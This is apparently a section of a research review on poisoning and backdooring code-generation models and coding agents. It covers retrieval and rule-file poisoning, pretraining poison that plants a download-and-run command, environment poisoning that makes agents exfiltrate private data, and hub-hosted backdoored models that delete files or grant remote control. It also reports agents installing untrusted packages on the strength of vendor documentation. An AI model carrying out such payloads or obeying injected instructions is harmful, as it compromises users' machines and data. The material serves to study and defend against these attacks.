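Retrieved documents can carry insecure code instead of a package name. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) tested this by adding vulnerable examples to the collection that a code generator consults. When the attacker knew what the developer would ask, seven planted examples, about 0.075% of the collection, gave a score of 0.42 on the study's measure of vulnerability. When the attacker could see only the collection, the score was 0.09 in one setting, even though a larger share of the collection was poisoned. Knowing the question seems to matter more than the number of planted examples.

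The poison barely changed how closely the generated code resembled the correct answers, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed it. Ye and colleagues also found no significant change in code quality in their attack.

*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) notes that retrieval systems now fetch security advice for writing code and repairing vulnerabilities. An attacker who can add to that advice may reach developers while they are trying to fix a flaw.

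None of these attacks changes the model's weights, so the assistant goes back to its usual suggestions once the operator deletes the poisoned document and any copies in caches or other indexes. But a package that a developer has already installed stays on the computer, and its name may remain in the project's files, where an assistant can read it later.

### Skills, rule files and vendor documentation

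*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes dependency steering, an attack in which a malicious skill leads the model to include a package of the attacker's choice in its code. The attacker no longer has to outrank other documents, because the user has already installed the skill and asked the agent to use it.

Rule files, which hold standing instructions such as a project's preferred coding style, give an attacker similar access because developers share them and coding agents read them along with the task. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) presents a program that searches for text that, when added to a harmless rule file, makes agents recommend nonexistent packages. It reports high success rates and finds that leading prompt-injection detectors don't reliably flag the altered files. An attacker can therefore cause more invented names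 instead of waiting for a model to produce them by accident.

Vendors' documentation can be a risk even if nobody has tampered with it, because it may tell readers to install a package whose name an outsider can claim. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, relays a press report on researchers who tracked installations with a beacon, a piece of code that reports back when it runs. The beacon recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's agent Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents and the people supervising them treat vendors' documentation as fact. The beacon shows that agents on company networks install such packages, but not how often or whether criminals have exploited this.

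### Checks before installation

The simplest check is to look the package up in the registry. This catches invented names that nobody has registered, but Spracklen and colleagues point out that it fails once an attacker registers one, which is the case that matters most. A lookup can also reject correct code when the import name differs from the package name. If the developer then tries to install the package by its import name, the package manager fetches whatever someone has registered under that name.

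Defences that stop a model from inventing names have the same weakness. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names against a list of real packages as the model writes them, and is meant to eliminate invented ones. If the defender copies that list from the registry after an attacker registers a name, the list will include the attacker's package. In the August 2026 test of eight models, adding retrieval reduced the share of nonexistent Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, while one alternative method of choosing the model's next token raised the share to 32.3%. Retrieval also gives the model more documents to rely on, so the source of those documents needs protection.

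In Spira and colleagues' tests, a web search before each download prevented most of the wrong addresses. They suggest building the search into the download tool so that the agent can't skip it. Searching failed when several projects had similar names. For one such project, Gemini 3 Flash searched every time but still gave the wrong address in 55% of runs. A search also can't help if the attacker's page ranks high in the results.

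An allowlist is a list of packages that a company has approved, and the package manager blocks all others. It doesn't depend on what the model suggests, so it works against invented, learned and retrieved names. Someone has to review each new package, however, and a hurried reviewer may approve a malicious one because the assistant's code needs it. An allowlist also doesn't help if an attacker takes over an approved package. Ye and colleagues add that strict lists would make software depend even more on a few popular packages.

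Developers can also pin versions by recording the exact version of each package a project uses, often with a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. Later installations then get the same files, even if an attacker publishes a malicious update. Pinning offers no protection if the package is already malicious when a developer first adds it, because later installations will get that same malicious version.

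A waiting period stops the package manager from installing any package or version published recently, for example in the last two weeks, which gives registries and security companies time to find malware. It works best against an attacker who registers a name just before using it. Ye and colleagues note that an attacker can plant the documents first and upload the package once the poison has proved effective, and a waiting period would delay that attack. An attacker can get around the delay by registering the name early with a harmless package. If the rule also covers new versions, the malicious update must be old enough to install too. The same rule delays urgent security fixes unless the company makes exceptions for them.

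Registries can reserve the most likely false names before attackers do. ClawHub told Spira and colleagues that it was considering this for high-risk names. Reserving names is manageable when all the leading models invent the same ones, such as Churilov's 104. It is much harder for repositories, because the six models produced 1,616 different addresses, right and wrong, for ten recent projects. Reserving the five most likely addresses for each project would have covered 24% to 84% of the wrong answers, depending on the project.

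## 2024–2026: Poisoned web text that makes an agent run a command

Planting text in pretraining data takes longer than planting it where an assistant will look it up, but a single success affects everyone who uses the finished model. In 2024 it was unclear whether an outsider could do this. Aghakhani and colleagues had needed only 160 poisoned files, but those were 0.2% of a small fine-tuning set. A pretraining corpus can contain trillions of tokens, and the developer trains the model further on carefully chosen data before releasing it, so a few hundred planted pages might have no effect on the released model.

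Carlini and others had already shown that outsiders could get text into such a corpus. Developers download Wikipedia as periodic snapshots, so an attacker can time edits to land just before one is taken. Carlini and others conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. That share of Wikipedia would make up about 0.27% of the pretraining data of OLMo, an open family of language models.

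### Counting documents instead of percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested what an attacker could do by poisoning a smaller share of the training data, 0.1%. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then made each into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. They tried four payloads, each in separate models.

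| What the attacker wanted | Trigger? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of prompts |
| A copy of the private text in the prompt | Yes | More leaked text than a hand-written extraction prompt obtained, in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Help with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent loss of safety |
| A preference for one product, or for a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

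The product preference is the closest of these to recommending a chosen software package, though the researchers did not test software packages. In one example, the poison praised one brand of printer over another, which changed which one the model preferred when any user asked about the two. But the researchers only compared the probabilities of two prewritten answers, so the result doesn't show how often the model would bring up the product unprompted.

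Gibberish was the easiest payload to plant. It survived post-training even when the poison made up 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) changed how researchers measure how hard it is to poison a model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models got about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the larger ones saw far more clean text. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, got about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

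The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which dilutes the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn, and in these experiments the two effects roughly cancelled out.

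Fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, and 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. This supports Aghakhani and colleagues' suspicion that the number of poisoned files matters more than their share of the data.

The figure of 250 poisoned documents cannot be assumed to hold for every backdoor. Anthropic's own summary limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Making a model output a working command may be harder than making it output gibberish, because almost every character of the command has to be right, including the web address in it. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training, and they left backdoors in agents to future work.

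The 250 documents also have to reach the training data. Both teams put the poison there themselves, as did the researchers who attacked code completion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied how poison could get there through public discussion interfaces, where visitors can post text on other people's websites. They developed an analysis called HalfLife to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and filtering. They conclude that such posts are a possible way to poison pretraining data, beyond well-known sources such as Wikipedia. They also stress that an attack's feasibility depends on whether the poison gets through the filters, which earlier studies had ignored.

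### From gibberish to a command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026 by a team from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, was the first test of whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent run a command. The payload is a single line that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and immediately runs it. The model has to learn only this fixed line. The attacker can change the script at any time, so the same backdoor could be used to steal passwords and later to delete files.

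The hypothetical attacker can only add documents to the pretraining corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data, the post-training or the harness.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, mostly from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. At the full poisoning rate of 0.1%, 100 million of those tokens were poison.

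They then trained each model to answer requests with terminal commands, using only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning mixed terminal tasks with general questions and safe replies to harmful requests. DPO reinforced the safe replies. Reinforcement learning on 200 practice tasks then rewarded commands that solved them. This is much less post-training than a commercial agent gets, but it has the same main stages.

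### A false rule in ordinary prose

The team compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. One, which Zhang and colleagues had used, imitates a chat transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the attacker's command. Chat systems mark where each speaker's turn begins, and each developer uses different markers. An outsider wouldn't know which markers the victim will use, so the researchers used 32 public formats and left out the one their own agents would use.

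The other kind of poison states a false rule as if it were ordinary technical knowledge, in a document such as a changelog, forum answer or manual page. One document, a note on a routine software fix, mentions in passing that a certain folder now requires the attacker's command as an installation step. Because these documents contain no conversations, the model gets no example of an assistant obeying the rule. It has to apply the rule from prose alone when it later acts as an agent.

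The team also compared two triggers. One is a string of unusual characters that almost never occurs in normal text. The attacker has to place it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, so this attack needs a second step after the model's release.

The other trigger is any file path that contains the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on computers at Anthropic or its customers, and a user might type one in a request, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training. Schuster and colleagues used the same idea in 2020, choosing triggers from text already in a victim's files.

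The researchers tested the agents after all post-training on about 1,000 new prompts per trigger, running each prompt 32 times. The next table shows the results, averaged over three training runs. The first figure is the share of prompts that produced the command at least once, and the figure in brackets is the share of all runs that did.

| Trigger and type of poison | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
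|---|---|---|---|
| Natural file path, false rule | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
| Natural file path, imitated conversation | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Rare string, false rule | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Rare string, imitated conversation | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The false rule worked far better than the imitated conversation, although it looks less like the behaviour the attacker wants. The researchers suggest that clean conversations in post-training overwrite a habit of replying in a certain way, but don't contradict a false fact about when a command is appropriate. This fits earlier work in which models acted on invented facts from training documents, but the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. The false rule is also harder to filter out, because a filter could look for transcripts full of chat markers,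 but a short technical note looks like millions of others.

### Reading the 92.7%

The 92.7% figure is the share of prompts for which the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries. On a single try, the largest model produced it about half the time, with rates from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three training runs. That is still very high, given that an agent might run the command without asking.

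The rare string produced the command in 1.8% of tries. Over 32 tries each, only 10.5% of prompts ever produced it, and those did so in about one try in six. If every prompt had the same 1.8% success rate, about 44% would have produced it at least once. The researchers justify the 32 tries by pointing out that an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a real agent would usually meet it in different tasks. Over 32 tasks drawn at random, the chance of at least one success would be about 44%, so the 10.5% understates what an attacker with many victims could expect.

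The results also varied a lot between training runs. For the natural path, the middle-sized model, with 1.7 billion parameters, produced the command on 24.4% to 83.5% of prompts. The smallest model's highest rate, 30.6%, was above the bottom of that range, and only the largest model was clearly separate from the others. With the rare string, the ranges for all three sizes were close together or overlapped.

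The comparison between triggers isn't quite fair either, because some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the test prompts. The prompts for the natural path were requests to set something up, and one published example asks the agent to use a remote setup script. A command that downloads and runs a script is a plausible answer to such a request. For the rare string, the researchers removed every task that involved downloading or installing, so the backdoor had to produce a command unrelated to the task.

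The researchers counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the model's answer, and they did not run the command. For a sample of answers from the agents poisoned with the false rule, another language model judged that 98.5% of the commands for the natural path and 93.7% of those for the rare string would download and run the script. The tests covered a single answer to each request, not a long session in which an agent reads files and corrects its own mistakes.

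### What ordinary testing would reveal

The researchers put an unpoisoned model of each size through the same training. None of these models produced the attacker's command, with or without a trigger, so the backdoor came from the poison.

On 300 standard terminal tasks, none of the poisoned models produced the command after post-training. When the researchers removed the rare string from the test prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of answers. The published controls don't include the setup requests with another company's name in the path, so it is unclear how precisely the backdoor depended on the word "anthropic". The backdoor did not depend on particular paths, since paths from the poison and paths the model had never seen worked equally well.

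Standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests, versus 58.3% for the clean model. After all training, the largest models poisoned with the false rule began 67.2% of terminal answers with the right command, versus 64.6% for the clean model.

Testing the model before post-training could also be misleading. With the rare string, the largest model produced the command on only 0.4% of prompts after pretraining but on 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning. The pretrained model hadn't yet learned to take part in a conversation. Clean fine-tuning taught it to answer requests, and the planted rule then affected its answers. DPO barely changed the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 10.5%.

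### Fewer documents

The poisoned documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 100 million tokens of poison is roughly 500,000 documents. The researchers also tried much smaller amounts. The next table gives selected results for the false rule after all post-training. Each result comes from a single training run.

| Model and training data | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Poison rate | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
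|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | Rare string | About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion | Natural path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
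| 1.7 billion, 40 billion | Natural path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The lowest poisoning rate that had any effect on the largest model was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. The agent produced the command at least once on 14 of 1,000 prompts, and on none without the trigger, so the effect was real but tiny. About one in 1,400 individual answers contained the command. The success rate was higher with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, but this difference is probably noise.

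No model of any size produced the command after training on 250 poisoned documents, with either trigger. This contradicts Souly and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because their documents were about eight times as long. Their 250 documents are therefore closer in total text to the 2,500 here. With that much poison, their models reliably produced gibberish, while this agent ran the command on hardly any prompts. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that teaching a model a precise command that survives post-training takes much more poison than teaching it to produce gibberish.

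With 50,000 poisoned documents, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the command on 20.8% of prompts, but the larger model, which was also trained on more clean data, did so on 0.8%. The two rates should have been similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, so the results do not show that a fixed number is enough for this payload regardless of corpus size. Repeated runs at 0.1% varied so much that single runs cannot settle the question.

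There is less evidence for the strongest attack at low poisoning rates than for the others. For the natural path on the largest model, the researchers report results for about 500,000 documents and for 250, but none in between. An attacker aiming for the 92.7% figure would therefore have to assume it takes 100 million tokens.

### What carries over to frontier models

The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack grew stronger with each increase in model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They say confirming this would take far more computing power than they had.

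All three models in the main experiment trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. The trend across them could therefore reflect model size, the amount of training per parameter, or both. The experiment also covered only three sizes, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

The bigger uncertainty is how much poison an attacker would need. If success depends on the poison rate, a larger corpus requires more poison. For StarCoder2's 913 billion distinct tokens, 0.1% would be 913 million tokens, or more than four and a half million documents of the length used here. If success depends mainly on the number of documents, half a million might be enough for a corpus of any size. Either would be a large campaign, and because every document would have to contain the attacker's address, a developer who noticed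 the same obscure address in half a million unrelated pages would have good reason to investigate.

Commercial training also differs from the experiment in ways that could help either attackers or defenders. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more high-quality data, and nobody knows whether the poison would survive it. The experiment assumed that every poisoned document entered the corpus, so its poisoning rates refer to what remains after filtering.

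For code assistants, the experiment's most important limit is that its payload is fixed. A model that adds subtle flaws suited to each program would be much harder to catch than one that repeats a known command. The experiment doesn't show that poisoned web text can plant this behaviour in an agent, and the researchers call this an open question.

The researchers discuss defences but test none. Developers could choose pretraining data by its source and give less weight to anonymous web text, but the researchers doubt that filtering is enough, because even a small amount of remaining poisoned text might work. They consider it more practical to check the agent's commands before they run, since every version of the attack has to end in the same kind of command. A harness could run commands in an isolated environment, block those not on an approved list, or ask a person before running a downloaded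 script. These checks protect against any trigger, including ones nobody has thought of. However, many legitimate tools are installed with commands of exactly this form, and a user who is asked often may approve them without reading.

### Poison in recordings of agents at work

Outsiders may find it easier to poison the data used to train an agent than a corpus of billions of pages. Developers often train a small, cheap agent on recordings of a stronger one carrying out tasks on websites or with software tools. The recordings include everything the stronger agent reads and every action it takes. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Malice in Agentland* that an attacker can poison these recordings without touching the dataset, a method they call environment poisoning.

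1. The attacker hides text in a web page or in the output of a tool. It contains a trigger and instructions to send private data to the attacker.
2. The stronger agent reads the page while the developer is recording, and obeys the instructions.
3. The recording goes into the training data as an example of good work.
4. The new agent learns to send private data when it sees the trigger.

The attack starts as an ordinary prompt injection, but the developer's own training turns it into lasting behaviour. The attacker needs to know what kinds of action the agent can take, but doesn't need access to the model or the training data.

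The researchers tested this on two benchmarks, one with customer-service tasks and one with tasks on websites. They poisoned 200 of 4,000 training samples (5%) in the first and 1,242 of 54,000 (2.3%) in the second. They also tested two attacks that are more direct, in which the attacker supplies either poisoned recordings or a model that already has a backdoor. All three attacks worked, and a small number of poisoned recordings was enough to make an agent leak private data in over 80% of tasks. Four guardrail models, which check an agent's inputs or actions for signs of danger, failed to stop the attack, as did a method that examines the model's weights.

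These agents had 3 to 8 billion parameters and did not write software, but the same risk applies to coding agents if developers record them working with public repositories and websites. An attacker's main difficulty is reaching enough of the recordings. A share of 2.3% to 5% is far larger than in the pretraining experiments, and to reach it the attacker would have to control many of the pages that the recording agent visits and overcome its resistance to prompt injection. But if the number of examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning, a few hundred successful injections might be enough in a much larger dataset.

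### Why some backdoors survive later training

In these experiments, supervised fine-tuning brought out the backdoor that the poisoned web text had planted, but in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, described earlier, it greatly weakened a backdoor in coding agents. Zhan and colleagues started with models that could already work as agents, so the backdoor was fully active before the clean fine-tuning began, whereas the models that learned from web text could not yet act on what they had learned.

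Zhan and colleagues also studied why clean training weakens some backdoors more than others. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the desired output. For a backdoor, the loss is low when the trigger makes the malicious action very likely. Each step of clean training moves the model's parameters θ a small distance η in the direction that most reduces the clean loss. To a first approximation, the backdoor's loss then becomes

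*L*<sub>backdoor</sub>(θ) − η (∇*L*<sub>backdoor</sub> · ∇*L*<sub>clean</sub>).

The term in brackets compares the direction that would strengthen the backdoor with the direction that improves performance on ordinary tasks. If the two are similar, the product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor as a side effect, but if they are opposed, clean training weakens it. A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and conflicts little with ordinary tasks. In experiments that varied one of these factors and held the other roughly constant, backdoors that started stronger or conflicted less tended to survive better.

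Someone who supplies a whole model can measure and adjust both factors before releasing it, as Zhan and colleagues did to strengthen their backdoors. An outsider who publishes web pages has no copy of the model to adjust and can only choose how to write the poison.

Reinforcement learning did little to remove backdoors in any of these studies. Boisvert and colleagues found that it made their agents better at their tasks but left the backdoor in place. If the trigger never appears during this training, the agent never performs the malicious action, so there is nothing to penalize. In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, which placed the trigger at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the backdoor's activation rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used only 100 situations, so the increase could be chance, and the researchers don't claim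 to have explained it.

Later training weakened backdoors most when it targeted the behaviour that the attacker had changed. Safety training overwrote the backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had planted to make chatbots help with harmful requests. Souly and colleagues got a similar result by training their German-speaking models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same kind of training brought it close to zero in an open model with 6.9 billion parameters.

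A developer who doesn't know the payload can't target it as precisely, but some payloads are easy to guess. Training an agent to always ask before running a downloaded script might weaken the backdoor planted through web text, whatever its trigger. The researchers who planted the backdoor did not test this.

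## 2025–2026: Backdoored code models offered for download

An attacker who trains and publishes a model doesn't have to get poisoned data past another developer's filters or make the backdoor survive that developer's post-training. Public hubs such as Hugging Face host many open-weight models that strangers have fine-tuned, and programmers can run them inside a coding tool on their own computers. In February 2025, the engineer Shrivu Shankar gave an early public demonstration of such a backdoor with BadSeek, an altered copy of an open-weight code model. It behaved normally for most requests but added an outside script to web pages it wrote.

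### What the attacker gains and gives up

The attacker in Aghakhani and colleagues' study supplied 160 of 80,000 fine-tuning files. Someone who publishes a model supplies all of its fine-tuning files, so they can poison a quarter of the data or more. The publisher also chooses the training method and can test the backdoor and retrain until it works. Zhan and colleagues assumed an attacker of this kind when they studied how long backdoors last in coding agents.

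An attacker who publishes a backdoored model needs people to choose it over the original, so it has to be good at ordinary programming. After publication, the attacker can't control who downloads the model, which harness they run it in or what projects they use it on. The backdoor therefore has to work in settings the attacker never saw.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a Northeastern University and Microsoft study of backdoored coding agents, points out that users can't inspect a model's weights as they can inspect source code. No established procedure certifies that a downloaded model is free of backdoors. But there is little evidence on how many developers would choose an unknown publisher's model, because the experiments begin after the victim has installed it.

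### A formatting style as the trigger

Programmers can lay out the same Python program in many ways, for example by breaking long lines in different places. Automatic formatters such as Black and Yapf apply one set of layout rules without changing what the code does. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used such a layout as a trigger. When a developer's formatter has arranged the code in the attacker's chosen style, the poisoned model completes it with a vulnerable function.

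The formatter supplies the trigger in every file, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything when the victim uses the model. Schuster and colleagues' triggers also came from the victim's own files, but a defender could search for those pieces of text, whereas a style has no fixed text to search for. Many projects also require a code style. Tran and colleagues checked the contribution rules of the most popular Python repositories on GitHub and found that 68% enforced one.

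The researchers mainly used Yapf, whose layout was the easiest to distinguish. Formatting had little effect on unaltered models, so the first stage of fine-tuning taught them to recognise and follow five common styles. The second stage used pairs of examples in which code in the trigger style was followed by a vulnerable function and similar code in another style was followed by a secure one.

This attack required far more poisoned data than the earlier attacks on code completion, with between 13,638 and 32,706 training examples for each flaw, about half of them vulnerable. The researchers first scanned six million files from public repositories for vulnerable code but found too little. Fine-tuning on what they found raised the rate of cross-site scripting only from 0.5% to 2.3%, so they had a language model write most of the examples.

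The three main models they attacked were Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion). Each poisoned copy carried one of five flaws from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. One was improper input validation, in which a program uses outside data without checking that it has the expected form. The reviewers of TrojanPuzzle had asked for an example with this flaw. The table gives the share of Qwen's answers that contained the flaw, with one try per prompt.

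| Flaw | Test files written by a model, trigger style | Real files, trigger style | Real files, no trigger | Original model, real files in trigger style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 94.9% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 87.6% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 93.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 94.1% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
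| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 67.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 95% for improper input validation comes from test files that a model wrote in the same way as the training examples. Results on the real files are a better guide, although the researchers chose files containing code in which the flaw could occur. The attack also worked on the other two models, Llama and DeepSeek, where the difference between prompts with and without the trigger averaged 60 and 62.4 percentage points, respectively.

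In randomly chosen real files in the trigger style, the rates ranged from 1.0% for SQL injection to 83.2% for cross-site scripting. The original model never wrote the cross-site scripting flaw in these files, many of which probably had nothing to do with web pages. The high rate would be a problem for the attacker, because a developer would have good reason to be suspicious if the model kept adding web code to a program that didn't need it.

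Tran and colleagues used CodeQL both to choose the vulnerable training examples and to count the successes, so a developer who ran the same checks on each suggestion would find every success in the table. The researchers report that the attack withstood a different checker, Meta's CodeShield. The attack hides when the payload will appear but, unlike CodeBreaker, does not disguise the payload itself.

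The poisoning also made the model worse at ordinary programming tasks. The original Qwen model solved 85.4% of the problems in HumanEval and 90.5% of those in MBPP, another set of short Python exercises. The five poisoned versions solved 73.8% to 82.9% of HumanEval and 80.7% to 84.4% of MBPP. The paper's summary reports a loss below 5%, but the drops range from 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points. Someone who compared a poisoned version with the original on both benchmarks could notice the difference, though it might look like the usual decline from specialising a model.

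Even when instructed to avoid the flaw, the model still wrote improper input validation in 94.9% of answers to prompts with the trigger. The researchers also tried further fine-tuning a smaller model on 8,000 secure scripts. This left its rate of improper input validation almost unchanged at 97.8% and lowered its rate of SQL injection from 72.4% to 60.2%. Fine-tuning on harmless code in several popular styles also weakened the attack only slightly.

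### Kerkoporta: a backdoor that calls a tool

A developer can reject a suggestion from a poisoned completion tool, but the coding agents that Syros and colleagues studied act without waiting for approval. The researchers named their attack after a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, according to one historian, someone left open in 1453.

At the start of a session, a harness gives the model a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a command, along with the format for requests to each. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the necessary details in that format. The harness checks the format, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The harness often has all the permissions of the person who started it.

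The payload in Kerkoporta is a request of this kind, called a tool call. Because it is correctly formed, the harness carries it out like any other. Many earlier agent backdoors produced ordinary text that a particular harness had to interpret as an action. Current harnesses use more standardised tool calls, which makes it easier for a model, and any backdoor in it, to work in several harnesses.

The trigger is a rare keyword in something the agent reads while working, such as a file's name or contents. After publishing the model, the attacker must therefore also get the keyword into a project that the victim's agent will examine. Tran and colleagues' attack doesn't require this step.

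Syros and colleagues tested three payloads. The first deletes the project's files, which also ends the task. The second changes the user's settings so that every command typed later goes to the attacker. The third opens a connection through which the attacker can control the computer. After the second or third, the agent continues the requested work. In their example, a user asks the agent to find unfinished items in a project, and the final reply mentions only those items.

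### Poison rate and unfamiliar projects

The researchers made their training data from recordings of a large Qwen model solving about 2,400 programming tasks in Claude Code. They inserted the trigger and the payload into copies of some recordings, then fine-tuned two smaller models, the 4-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. Both are small enough to run on consumer hardware, which makes them attractive to download. Fine-tuning needed only one data-centre graphics processor.

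They then asked the agents to do harmless tasks in five open-source projects not used in training, with 20 runs per project. The agents came across the trigger in 90 to 99 of every 100 runs. The next table shows how often the payload ran and had its intended effect in those runs.

| Payload | 4 billion parameters, less poison | 4 billion, more poison | 9 billion, less poison | 9 billion, more poison |
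|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the project's files | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Reports the user's commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Gives the attacker remote control | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

"Less" means one poisoned recording for every four clean ones, and "more" means one for every two. The researchers call these poison rates of 25% and 50%. They also added an extra clean recording for each poisoned one, so by their formula poisoned recordings made up about 17% and 25% of all the training data.

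The poisoning rate mattered much less on new tasks of the same kind as those in training, where the backdoor succeeded 85.9% to 100% of the time at both rates. An attacker who tested only on such tasks would overestimate how well the backdoor works elsewhere. At the lower rate, results also differed greatly between projects. The smaller model executed each payload in at least 90% of runs in Typer, a library for building command-line programs, but in none of the runs in cli-spinners, a collection of loading animations.

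These amounts are far larger than the 50 to 90 examples Souly and colleagues used to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. Syros and colleagues conclude that current coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models. Their experiment raised the number of poisoned recordings and the poisoned share of the data at the same time, so it can't show which one the attack depends on.

### Why paired clean examples reduce false triggers

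A model can learn the wrong cue from poisoned recordings. If many of them show the agent running the payload right after it lists the files in a folder, the model might run the payload after any such listing, and the first users would discover the backdoor.

To prevent this, the researchers paired each poisoned recording with the clean recording it came from. The two are the same until the trigger appears. The agent then runs the payload in the poisoned version and continues with the task in the clean one. Since the folder listing occurs in both, the model can't use it to predict which will happen, but it can use the trigger. Tran and colleagues' pairs of vulnerable and secure examples work the same way.

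In eleven of the twelve combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared in runs without the trigger. The exception was the larger model with the remote-control payload and the higher poison rate, which had a false-trigger rate of 5%. All of its false triggers came from one project, where the payload appeared in a quarter of the runs without the trigger. The low rates fit the explanation, but the researchers ran no test without the paired recordings, so it is unknown how much the recordings contributed.

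### Lost skill and what reinforcement learning restored

Supervised fine-tuning planted the backdoor but made both models worse at programming. This method trains a model to imitate recordings of another model, step by step. In real work, an agent has to continue from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes, which it doesn't practice when imitating recordings. Such training can also overwrite skills the model already had.

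In many of the new failures, the agent ran out of time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the larger model exceeded the time limit 46 times before fine-tuning and 92 times after. The researchers suspect that the models had learned to reason at greater length, like the model in the recordings.

The poison may not have caused the performance losses. Earlier work that Syros and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their performance by about five points, which is close to the losses here. The published comparison doesn't include a model fine-tuned on the same recordings without the poison, which would have settled the question.

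The researchers then briefly trained the model with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 tasks. The model attempted each task several times, a program checked the results, and the training made the more successful attempts more likely. This gave the model practice at continuing from its own steps. The table shows average scores out of 100, including tasks on which the agent ran out of time. TerminalBench-Lite is a set of tasks for agents that work through a command line.

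| Model and benchmark | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

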